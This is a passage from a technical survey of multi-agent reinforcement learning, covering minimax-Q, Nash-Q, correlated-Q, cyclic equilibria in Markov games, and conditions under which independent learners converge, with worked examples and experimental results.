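| Boutilier's game, penalty −100, noisy | 12 | 0 | 39 | – |

Decentralised Q-learning's performance drops sharply when the noisy penalty game goes from three agents to four. It solved the version without noise in every trial with up to five agents, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the failure. Noise may not fully explain it either, because the noisy game also changes the average payoffs. Its payoffs of 12 and 6 average 9, compared with 2 in the game without noise, so agents gain much less from finding the optimum.

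In Boutilier's game, decentralised Q-learning found the best outcome in all trials without the penalty, but in only 6% with a penalty of −100. In the other 94%, the agents took the safe branch. Each agent explored 5% of the time throughout, picking one of two actions at random. Even agents that have agreed on an action therefore fail to match on about 4.9% of visits, and the penalty lowers their average reward by about 4.9 per visit. Before they agree, they fail to match about half the time, so the safe reward of 7 looks far better.

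As its theory predicts, distributed Q-learning found the optimum in 100% of trials in every game without randomness, but in at most 7% once payoffs were noisy. Recursive FMQ did best overall in the single-state games. In the noise-free version of the penalty game for larger groups, WoLF found the optimum in every trial with two to five agents. However, it never found the optimum in the climbing game, and did so in only 8% of trials of the noise-free Boutilier game with the −100 penalty.

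These percentages depend heavily on tuning. In the single-state games, Matignon and colleagues reduced the decentralised and hysteretic learners' exploration over time, on a schedule tuned by trial and error for each game and number of agents. In the two-agent penalty game with $k = -100$, decentralised Q-learning succeeded in 73% of trials when the exploration temperature shrank by 0.2% per play, 97% at 0.3%, 62% at 1%, and none at 10%. Nobody would know the right schedule in advance for a new problem. The tuning may also explain why the hysteretic learners did better with five agents than with four.

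Adding more learners doesn't always make a problem harder. In one simulation, 270 independent learners each controlled a small actuator on a surface and had to push an object to a goal. After 300 trials, decentralised Q-learners took about 20 steps to do this, and their policies kept changing. Perfect control without random disturbances would take three steps. That is a respectable result for so many agents, and the likely reason is that at most 16 of them could touch the object at once. Each agent also explored only once in 2,000 steps, so at least one agent explored on about 13% of steps.

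## Learning values for joint actions

Independent learners face a changing environment because each of them averages over actions it doesn't see. An agent that sees the full joint action $a$ doesn't need to average, because the next state follows $P(s'|s,a)$, which doesn't depend on any agent's policy. Suppose player 2 in the matching game goes from showing heads 90% of the time to 10%. The two entries in an independent learner's table swap values, but a match still pays 1 and continues the game, and a mismatch still ends it. The new policy changes only how often each joint action occurs, so old records of what each joint action led to stay valid.

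A joint-action learner therefore keeps an entry $Q_i(s,a)$ for every state and joint action, and updates it with

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

The rewards and transitions behind this update are fixed, but $V_i(s')$, the value that the agent assigns to the next state, is hard to determine because it depends on how everyone will play there. In the matching game, the entry for a match should be $1 + V/2$. This is 4/3 if player 2 does its best to avoid matching from then on, and 2 if player 2 keeps matching forever.

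One way to compute $V$ is to predict the other agents' actions. The joint-action learners that Claus and Boutilier studied count how often a partner has taken each action and assume the same frequencies in future. But $V$ then changes as the partners learn, so some of the non-stationarity returns. The methods below compute $V$ from the table itself, using a fixed assumption about how the players will behave.

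### Minimax-Q

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed minimax-Q for two-player zero-sum games. The learner assumes that its opponent will always do the most damaging thing available. It stores a table $Q(s,a,o)$ over states, its own actions $a$ and the opponent's actions $o$, along with a value $V(s)$ and a mixed action $\pi(s,\cdot)$ for each state. Each step goes as follows:

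1. In state $s$, take a random action with some small probability, and otherwise draw one from $\pi(s,\cdot)$.
2. Observe the opponent's action $o$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and move $Q(s,a,o)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.
3. Treat the entries for state $s$ as a matrix game and solve it for a new $\pi(s,\cdot)$ and $V(s)$.
4. Shrink the step size.

The third step is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The learner looks for probabilities $\pi(a)$ and a number $v$ that

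$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o) \ge v \;\text{ for every } o$$

with the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. Each constraint requires the mixture to earn at least $v$ against one of the opponent's actions, so the largest feasible $v$ is what the learner can guarantee against all of them.

Suppose player 1's table in the matching game holds 1.2 for a heads match, 1.0 for a tails match and 0 for both mismatches. Showing heads with probability $p$ earns $1.2p$ against heads and $1-p$ against tails. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when they are equal, at $p = 0.455$, so $V = 0.545$. If both players then show tails, the target is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.545 = 1.273$, and a step size of 0.1 raises the tails entry to 1.027. Solving the game again gives $p = 0.461$ and $V = 0.553$. With more play, both match entries approach 4/3, and $V$ approaches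 the correct value of 2/3.

This works because each update is a noisy step of Shapley's operator, applied to the values of joint actions instead of states. The operator shrinks errors and doesn't depend on any agent's current policy, so its solution stays fixed while the agents learn. The error bound for independent learners had an extra term because the solution moved whenever the others learned, and that term is zero here.

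Littman had no convergence proof for minimax-Q in 1994. In 1996, he and Csaba Szepesvári proved that it converges under the usual step-size conditions and with infinitely many visits to every joint action in every state. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) points out that the opponent need not settle on a fixed strategy, or even play well, as long as it keeps trying all its actions. However, minimax-Q doesn't exploit a weak opponent. Against a player 2 who shows heads 99% of the time, it would still learn to choose heads and tails with equal probability.

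### The soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a toy version of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. Each picks one of five actions (north, south, east, west or stand), and the two moves are carried out in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A player scores a point by carrying the ball into the goal. The board then resets, and a randomly chosen player starts with the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

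If an attacker always takes the same action in a given position, a defender who can predict that action can block the attacker forever. To guarantee an opening, the attacker has to randomise, for example between standing still and moving south.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's action. One of each pair trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a second learner of its own kind. He then froze the policies and tested each against the random player, a hand-written policy with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a fresh Q-learner trained to beat that frozen policy. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

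| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained on random | Minimax-Q, trained on itself | Q-learning, trained on random | Q-learning, trained on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written policy | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Its own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The game is symmetric, so an optimal policy would win about half its games against even the best challenger. The minimax-Q policies won fewer, which means they hadn't converged. Littman described the better one as beatable "but only barely", a generous description of a policy that won 37.5% of its games. The shortfall isn't very surprising, because the grid has 760 states (380 placements of the players, times two for the ball) with 25 joint actions in each, so a million steps give each entry only about 53 visits on average.

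The minimax-Q learners had two advantages over the Q-learners, which scored zero. They saw the opponent's actions, and they could randomise. A greedy Q-learning policy is deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, so no Q-learner could have scored against a good enough challenger, however well it had trained. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomising than for joint-action tables as a solution to non-stationarity. In the middle row, the Q-learner that trained against another Q-learner beat both minimax-Q policies. Littman attributed this to luck, since its defence happened to be perfect against that particular opponent.

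In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, written years later, Littman judged the paper somewhat naive, with small experiments and no guarantees. He accepted the criticism of his test design that an uncooperative opponent can keep a minimax-Q learner away from much of the state space during training, so the learner may play very badly in the test. He preferred the guarantees of R-Max, a 2002 algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. R-Max builds a model of the game and assumes the largest possible reward wherever it has too little data, which leads it to explore unfamiliar states. Littman also wished he had written more about general-sum games, though he doubted that anyone can meaningfully solve them.

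### Carrying the idea to general-sum games

In a general-sum game, an opponent pursues its own interests and has no particular reason to choose the action that hurts the agent most. Guarding against the worst case is still safe, but it can be far too pessimistic. For example, two drivers at a crossing would never get across if each expected the other to crash into them on purpose. Researchers therefore kept the joint-action table and replaced the rule for computing $V$.

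| Method | Value the agent assigns to the next state | Whose rewards the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Foe-Q | what the agent can guarantee itself, as in minimax-Q | its own |
| Friend-Q | the largest entry in its own table | its own |
| Nash-Q | its payoff in a Nash equilibrium of all players' tables | everyone's |
| Correlated-Q | its payoff in a correlated equilibrium of all players' tables | everyone's |

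In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) have each agent keep a Q-table for every player. At each state the tables together define a matrix game, and the agent solves it for a Nash equilibrium and uses the equilibrium payoffs as $V$. Hu and Wellman prove convergence when, roughly, the matrix games that come up during learning all have a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff, or all have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player loses if another deviates.

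Both conditions are demanding, and the game of two drivers at a crossing meets neither. The drivers' best outcomes differ because each wants to be the one who goes. In all three Nash equilibria, a driver is also worse off if the other goes instead of waiting. The conditions must also hold for every intermediate table, including the inaccurate early ones. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) say in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* that a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy the conditions, and that whether it does is hard to check in advance.

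The conditions aren't necessary for convergence, though. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games that violated them. It always converged in the first, which has a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. In both games, agents that learned with Nash-Q were more likely than single-agent Q-learners to reach a jointly optimal path.

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) reinterprets Nash-Q as two simpler algorithms. An agent that treats the other player as a friend takes the largest entry in its own table, and one that treats it as a foe uses the minimax rule. Neither rule enlarges errors, so the tables always converge. But the learned values have their intended meaning only if the label is correct. For example, an agent that uses the friend rule with a rival expects payoffs that depend on the rival's cooperation.

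Correlated-Q, by Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall, uses a correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. There may be infinitely many of these, so the designer picks a selection rule. The "utilitarian" rule, for example, maximises the players' total payoff. In *Correlated Q-Learning* (2005), Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich prove that some versions converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum and common-interest games, the two classes where simpler rules already worked. In other games, the evidence for convergence is experimental. Shoham and his co-authors question where the agents would get the shared signal that a correlated equilibrium needs.

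### Two agents, two equilibria

Nash-Q requires all the agents to settle on the same equilibrium. Consider a state in which two agents each choose A or B, and the game then ends:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has one equilibrium where both agents choose A and another where both choose B. In a third, each agent picks its favourite action with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. Suppose the agents have learned identical, accurate tables, but agent 1's solver returns the first equilibrium and agent 2's returns the second. Agent 1 then plays A, agent 2 plays B, and both get nothing. Selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff doesn't help, because the total is 3 in both of the first two.

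The mistake also spreads to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state lets agent 1 either stop and take 1.5 or continue to the table above, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Agent 1 expects 2 from the table, so it values continuing at 1.8, continues, and gets 0 instead of 1.5. Agent 2 expected agent 1 to stop, because it assigns agent 1 a payoff of 1 in the later state. The two agents disagree about what the earlier state is worth, even though they agree on every reward and transition in the game.

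Bowling and Veloso explain that agents cannot learn first and agree on an equilibrium afterwards, because the equilibrium chosen at one state changes that state's value, which changes the equilibria of the states that lead to it. The number of equilibria can also grow exponentially with the number of states. Ten states like the one above allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations.

### When the Q-values are not enough

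Even when a game has only one stationary equilibrium, so there is no need to select among several, correct Q-values may not be enough to recover it. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) show this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with a two-state game in which only one player has a choice in each state. That player can keep the game in its current state or send it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

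| State (who chooses) | Action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1) | keep | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (player 1) | send | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 (player 2) | keep | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 (player 2) | send | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

No pair of deterministic choices is stable. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back, so that player 1 can send again and earn player 2 another 3. But if player 2 sends, player 1 does better to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, and then player 1 prefers to send. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players choose randomly, with player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. This is odd because each player always knows exactly what the other has done before moving.

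The last two columns give the Q-values in that equilibrium. In state 1, player 1's values for keeping and sending are both 4, and so are player 2's in state 2. Each player is indifferent, as it must be to randomise. But equal Q-values don't determine whether a player should send with probability 5/12 or, say, 3/4.

3/4 would be right in a slightly different game, where player 1 gets a reward of 1 instead of 0 for sending, and 4 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. All eight Q-values stay the same, but in the new equilibrium player 2 sends with probability 3/4. The value of state 2 to player 1 drops from 5.33 to 4, which offsets the extra reward in both entries. An algorithm that turns a Q-table into a policy must return the same policy for both games, so it must be wrong about at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type, which they call NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"),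 has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

Value iteration in this game never settles. If we start it from zero, then from the fifth iteration on the policies repeat every five iterations. Value iteration works backwards from the end of the game, so we reverse the order to get a plan for actual play:

| Stage of the cycle | Player 1, in state 1 | Player 2, in state 2 |
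|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | send |
| 2 | send | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep |
| 4 | keep | keep |
| 5 | keep | send |

If play begins in state 1 at stage 1, player 1 sends, then player 2 keeps for three steps and sends the game back. Neither player can gain by deviating while the other follows this schedule, which Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium. From that starting point, the value is about 6.8 for player 1 and 6.2 for player 2, compared with 4 and 5.3 in the stationary equilibrium. The players need a shared clock to know which stage they are in.

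Cycles are common. In randomly generated turn-taking games, nearly half of the cases where value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic one. In the rest, one existed but value iteration missed it. Value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of all the turn-taking games. When both players moved at once, with 10 states and 3 actions each, there were 26% of games in which none of the eight selection rules tested reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

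The theorem rules out methods that derive the policy from Q-values alone. Zinkevich and colleagues concede that storing state values as well might get around this, and the value of state 2 does differ between the two games above. Another option is to update policies by regret. In the 2019 paper *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, two learners that did this found the stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game, which learners that relied on Q-values could not do. A regret learner keeps a record of its past play, so it still has a policy when Q-values are tied.

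### What joint-action tables cost

All these methods assume that an agent sees what the others did. A robot may be able to watch its teammates move, but a firm doesn't usually see its competitors' internal decisions. Nash-Q and correlated-Q also need to know the other agents' rewards, which real opponents have good reason to hide.

The table grows with the product of the agents' action counts. For two soccer players this means 25 entries per state instead of 5, which is manageable. A Nash-Q learner keeps one such table for each agent, so with seven agents and six actions each it needs nearly two million entries per state and must collect data for all of them.

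Learning joint-action values also takes more computation. Minimax-Q solves a linear program after every step, although in turn-based games such as checkers, taking a maximum and minimum is enough. Nash-Q has to find a Nash equilibrium each time, which is much harder. As a compromise, many neural-network methods use a centralised critic to estimate joint-action values during training. The agents no longer need it once they act on their own.

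### Is an equilibrium the right target?

Some researchers doubted that learners should be aiming at equilibria in the first place. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complain that the field proposes learning rules and checks whether they converge to a Nash equilibrium, without saying why anyone should want that. They give this game as an example, with the row player's payoff first:

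| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player a higher payoff than Up, so the equilibrium is (Down, Left), with payoffs of 2 and 1. But if the game repeats and the row player keeps playing Up, a column player that notices this will switch to Right, and the payoffs become 3 and 2. A learner that only responds to its opponent would never teach it to switch in this way, because Up is always the worse response.

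They also note that equilibrium players never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. To design an agent that earns as much as it can, they would start with a class of likely opponents. The agent should do nearly as well as possible against that class, earn at least the amount it can guarantee itself against any other opponent, and do well against copies of itself. Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham built an algorithm that meets these criteria, but only for two-player repeated games and opponents with fixed strategies.

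The example counts against stationary equilibria, which Nash-Q looks for, but not against equilibria in general. (Up, Right) can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the column player answers any play of Down with Left from then on. Playing Down would then gain the row player 1 once and lose 1 in every later round, which isn't worth it when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) say that equilibrium of the repeated game is the natural benchmark when the same two players meet every time, and that teaching has little benefit in a large population of strangers.

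Fudenberg and Levine agree that there has been a "rush to equilibrium", and that convergence to equilibrium shouldn't be the main reason to study a learning rule. But for economists, the central question is still when play will come to look like an equilibrium. The tournament doesn't persuade them either, because every tournament has a winner, and what matters is whether the players as a group behave as the equilibrium predicts.

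In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) argues that the critics didn't go far enough. Robot soccer has 22 players making decisions ten times a second with incomplete information, and he saw little hope of finding an equilibrium for it with the methods of the time. He would rather choose a learning method for each problem, and he defends single-agent methods as a useful first attempt even where their assumptions fail.

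The objection is strongest against Nash-Q and correlated-Q. In a zero-sum game, a minimax-Q learner that reaches an equilibrium policy has a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does. In a general-sum game, an agent that plays its part in one equilibrium may get nothing if the others are playing a different one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) agrees with the critics about general-sum games and calls Nash equilibrium a poor learning target there, even setting aside how hard it is to compute. It concludes that the value-iteration approach is viable only in specially structured games, and that elsewhere the realistic targets are correlated equilibria whose policies change over time.

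## Conditions under which independent learners converge

Some groups of independent learners provably converge if they learn in particular ways or play particular kinds of game. Unlike joint-action learners, they can't avoid non-stationarity by observing the other agents' actions, and the Q-learning convergence theorem doesn't cover them while the others are still learning. In 2001 Bowling and Veloso proposed that a learning method should be rational, meaning that it approaches a best response whenever the others' policies converge, and convergent, meaning that players who all use it approach an equilibrium. Ordinary Q-learning is rational but not convergent. Minimax-Q is convergent in zero-sum games but not rational, because it plays safe even against a weak opponent.

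### Fast policies, slow values

An independent Q-learner's target moves because the other players change how they act in the current state and because the learner's own estimate of the next state's value changes. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a method that nearly removes the second cause in two-player zero-sum games where neither player sees the other's actions. They published the method in 2021 with two other co-authors.

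Each player keeps a Q-table over states and its own actions, and a separate table $v_i(s)$ of state values. It picks actions with probability $\pi_i(a_i|s)$ proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a_i)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. After receiving $r_i$ and moving from $s$ to $s'$, it updates both tables:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi_i(a_i|s)}\left[r_i + \gamma v_i(s') - Q_i(s,a_i)\right]$$

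$$v_i(s) \leftarrow v_i(s) + \beta\left[\sum_{a} \pi_i(a|s)\,Q_i(s,a) - v_i(s)\right]$$

Dividing by $\pi_i(a_i|s)$ makes all the entries in a state update at the same average speed, so rarely chosen actions don't lag behind. The step size $\beta$ must shrink faster than $\alpha$. For example, on the $n$th visit to a state, $\alpha$ could be $n^{-0.6}$ and $\beta$ could be $1/n$. On the 10,000th visit, $\alpha$ is about 0.004 and $\beta$ is 0.0001, and the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ keeps growing with further visits.

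The values $v_i$ barely change while the Q-table and the policy adapt, so each state is nearly a fixed matrix game whose entries are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Leslie and Collins had already proved that learners with this adjusted step size settle near an equilibrium in repeated zero-sum games. The learners can therefore settle near an equilibrium of each state's matrix game before $v_i$ changes much, and $v_i$ moves slowly towards that game's value. This is a slow version of Shapley's value iteration. In the matching game with $\gamma = 1/2$, the values start at zero and at first move towards 1/2, but the matrix game's value rises as they do, until both reach 2/3.

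Each player estimates values from its own experience, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ need not sum to zero, and the matrix games are then not quite zero-sum. Much of the proof deals with this discrepancy. If the two players' entries sum to at most $d$ in every cell, their value estimates come to sum to at most slightly more than $d$. Discounting by $\gamma$ then brings the sums of the next round of entries below $d$, so the discrepancy shrinks to zero over repeated rounds.

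The value estimates end up within a fixed multiple of $\tau$ of the equilibrium values. With two actions each, that multiple is at best about 14 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 290 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ requires a $\tau$ of about 0.0003, at which a player tries an action that looks 0.01 worse less than once in a trillion choices. The bound may well be loose, and it comes with no estimate of how long learning takes. The guarantee for policies covers only their average over time, not the policies in use.

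In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) use learners that update at three speeds. The Q-table changes fastest, the policy moves more slowly towards the best-looking action, and the value table changes slowest. With suitable step sizes, the same learners approach an approximate equilibrium both in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share a reward, and they need no information about which kind of game they are in.

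The shared-reward case needed a different proof, because several equilibria can have different values and Shapley's contraction argument fails. Donmez and colleagues instead show that the value estimates almost never fall. Each policy update moves towards an action that looks better for everyone, so the shared value rises apart from errors that fade, and it can't rise forever. The equilibrium it reaches may be a poor one. Because the players never stop exploring, the final policies can miss an exact equilibrium by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest reward, where $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 2 times the largest reward, in a game whose values can't exceed 10 times the largest reward.

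### Players that learn at different speeds

Another option is for one player to learn faster than the other. Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich studied this in 2020 with policy-gradient learners, which change their policies a little at a time in the direction that most increases their own return. In a two-player zero-sum game, the fast player is close to a best response most of the time, so the slow player is in effect improving its return against a worst-case opponent. That objective doesn't depend on how the opponent learns. The guarantee applies to the slow player's policies, averaged over training. Ozdaglar and colleagues object that the players must settle who learns slowly, which is a form of coordination.

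Bowling and Veloso proposed WoLF ("win or learn fast") in 2001. Each player changes its policy in small steps when it is winning and in larger steps when it is losing. A player counts itself as losing if, according to its Q-table, its current policy is worse than the average of its past policies.

Matching pennies shows why this helps. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the Matcher and the Mismatcher play heads, and let $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$. The Matcher's expected payoff is then $xy$. If both players follow their own gradients, $x$ changes in proportion to $y$, and $y$ in proportion to $-x$. If they learn at the same rate, $(x,y)$ circles the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever.

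Suppose the winner moves at speed $w$ and the loser at a higher speed $f$. Starting from $x = 0$ and $y = y_0 > 0$, the Matcher wins until $y$ falls to zero, and over that quarter-turn $f x^2 + w y^2$ stays constant. At the end, $x = y_0\sqrt{w/f}$, so the players are closer to the equilibrium than when they started. They swap roles after each quarter-turn, and each quarter-turn shrinks the distance by the same factor. If the loser moves twice as fast as the winner, a full turn cuts the distance to a quarter.

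Bowling and Veloso proved that WoLF converges in repeated games with two players and two actions each. For larger games and games with several states, the evidence that it converges is experimental. WoLF also doesn't help players find a good equilibrium, as its failure in the climbing game showed.

### Policies that stay fixed for a phase

Decentralised Q-learning, which Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel published in 2017, stops the drift completely for long stretches. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, describe the original method and then extend it. In the original, the players agree in advance on the times at which they may change policy. During the phase between two such times, each player follows a fixed deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions. Every player's induced MDP is therefore fixed, and ordinary Q-learning works.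 At the end of the phase, each player does the following:

1. It keeps its policy if, in every state, the chosen action is within a small tolerance of the best entry in its Q-table.
2. Otherwise it still keeps the policy with some probability $\lambda$, called inertia.
3. If it does neither, it switches to a random policy among those that pass the test in step 1.

Inertia matters because all agents revise their policies at once. Suppose two agents earn a reward for choosing the same action but currently choose different ones. Each learns that it should switch. If both always switch, they never match. With $\lambda = 0.2$, exactly one of them switches with probability $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so they match after about three phases on average.

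The method works in weakly acyclic games. In these games, players can get from any deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, with one player changing policy at a time. All shared-reward games are weakly acyclic. Matching pennies is not, because it has no deterministic equilibrium. Outside this class, the players may cycle within a small set of policies.

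The tolerance is a weak point because it must be smaller than the smallest difference between two unequal Q-values that any player could face in the game, and the players cannot know that difference beforehand.

Yongacoglu and colleagues remove the requirement that players agree on a timetable, which is awkward for players who are supposed to be independent. Each player chooses its own phase lengths, as long as no phase is more than $R$ times as long as another. Some players then change policy in the middle of others' phases, which leaves out-of-date samples in the others' Q-tables. A constant step size fixes this by discounting old samples quickly. For example, suppose an entry has had 1,000 updates when another player switches policy. The weight on the old samples falls to 1% after 99,000 more updates with step sizes of $1/n$, but after only 56 with a constant step size of 0.08.

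A constant step size leaves permanent noise in the table, so the tolerance has to be large enough to allow for it. The theorem's guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than convergence. For any chosen probability below 1, if the step sizes are small enough and the phases long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with at least that probability at any late enough time.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested this on a game with two players, two actions and two states, one cheap and one expensive. Matching the other player's action lowers the immediate cost in both states. But in the expensive state, players who match escape to the cheap one only 25% of the time, and players who differ escape 90% of the time, so in equilibrium they match in the cheap state and differ in the expensive one. Each player drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. Over 500 trials, the share of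 pairs at an equilibrium grew as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an equilibrium | 26.4% | 62.0% | 72.8% | 97.4% | 98.4% |

The proof relies on a minimum chance of reaching an equilibrium within a set number of rounds of revision. For this small game, at these settings, that minimum is about 7 in a trillion. The experiment shows that the method can be much faster in a tiny game than this figure suggests, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

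### Games with a potential

In some games the drift itself leads to an equilibrium. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the starting state and the joint policy that tracks every player's gains:

$$\Phi(s,\pi') - \Phi(s,\pi) = V_i(s,\pi') - V_i(s,\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are any two joint policies that differ only in player $i$'s policy, and the equation must hold for every player and every starting state. If a player gains 3 by changing only its own policy, $\Phi$ also rises by 3. When all players share a reward, their common value function is such a potential.

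Matching pennies can't have a potential function $\Phi$. Each of the four switches in its best-response cycle gains the switching player 2, so $\Phi$ would have to rise by 8 while returning to its starting value. In a potential game, no sequence of improvements by one player at a time can return to its starting point. A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ from every state is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing its policy alone.

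A stochastic game may not be a Markov potential game even if the matrix game in each state has a potential. In the keep-or-send game that Zinkevich and colleagues used to show the limits of Q-values, only one player has a choice in each state, so that player's own reward serves as a potential there. But the game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot be a Markov potential game, since every finite Markov potential game has one.

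Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, prove that independent learners converge in these games. The learning speeds are the reverse of those in the zero-sum method. Each player updates its Q-table quickly, taking the value of the next state from the table's current entries instead of from a slow table, and moves its policy slowly towards the action with the largest entry. Each player's table therefore stays close to the true Q-values of the current joint policy, so each small policy step is an improvement for the player who takes it.

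The players all take these steps at the same time, and two changes that each help alone can hurt in combination. But the interaction between small steps is second-order, so it matters less and less as the steps shrink over time. Maheshwari and colleagues show that, in the limit of tiny steps, $\Phi$ rises at a rate at least proportional to the total amount the players could still gain by best responses, so it stops rising only at an equilibrium. The policies therefore approach the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1. The players may use different step sizes, within a constant factor of each other, and they don't need to know that other players exist.

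The result gives no convergence rate, and it doesn't show that the players are more likely to reach good equilibria than bad ones. The players also keep exploring at a constant rate, so each Q-table reflects partners who sometimes act at random. Strictly, the limit should therefore be an equilibrium of the game with that exploration included.

### Players who control their own states

In many systems, each agent has its own state and affects the others only through rewards. Examples are wireless transmitters that interfere with one another and households that buy electricity at a common price. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each player's next state depends only on its own state and action. Each player sees only its own state, action and reward, and doesn't know its transition probabilities. The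 other players' learning changes a player's rewards but never its transitions.

Etesami represents a player's policy by the long-run fraction of time the player spends on each of its own state-action pairs. The players' states evolve independently, so the long-run probability of any combination of their states and actions is the product of these fractions. Each player's average reward is therefore linear in its own fractions when the others' are fixed. This turns the stochastic game into a single-state game in which each player picks a list of fractions, so regret methods apply again.

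For arbitrary rewards, average regret falls as $T^{-1/2}$ after $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Learning time depends on the players' separate state spaces rather than the joint one. With ten players and ten states each, every player learns about its own ten states instead of ten billion joint states.

Independent learners can't be expected to find a Nash equilibrium for arbitrary rewards, because finding one is hard even with a single state. Etesami proves that the policies in use converge near one under a condition called variational stability. Roughly, this means that the players' combined improvement directions always point towards the equilibrium. In matching pennies they point at right angles to it, so gradient learners circle it. Etesami also reports a 2026 result by Jordan and Kamgarpour that in potential games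 of this type, players who see only part of their own states and don't communicate still learn approximate equilibria. The amount of data they need grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

### Average policies and current policies

Many guarantees for zero-sum games, including the one for V-learning, cover an average or mixture of past policies. In matching pennies, for example, two no-regret learners can cycle indefinitely while their average policies approach playing heads and tails with equal probability. The average is of little use to players whose results depend on their current policies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, add that it isn't clear how to average policies stored in neural networks. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the current policies themselves approach an equilibrium.

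Fiegel and colleagues show that it also has a drawback when players see only their own actions and payoffs. Their proof uses a matrix game in which the row player wants to avoid losing. The table gives the row player's probability of losing, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive or negative number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | $2/3 - \varepsilon$ | $1/3 + \varepsilon$ |
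| **Row 2** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The column player's equilibrium policy is to choose each column with probability 0.5, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The row player should choose row 1 with probability 0.59 if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 0.43 if $\varepsilon = -0.05$, so it needs to find out which game it is in. But against the column player's equilibrium policy, both rows lose exactly half the time in both games, so the row player can learn which game it is in only when the column player deviates from that policy.

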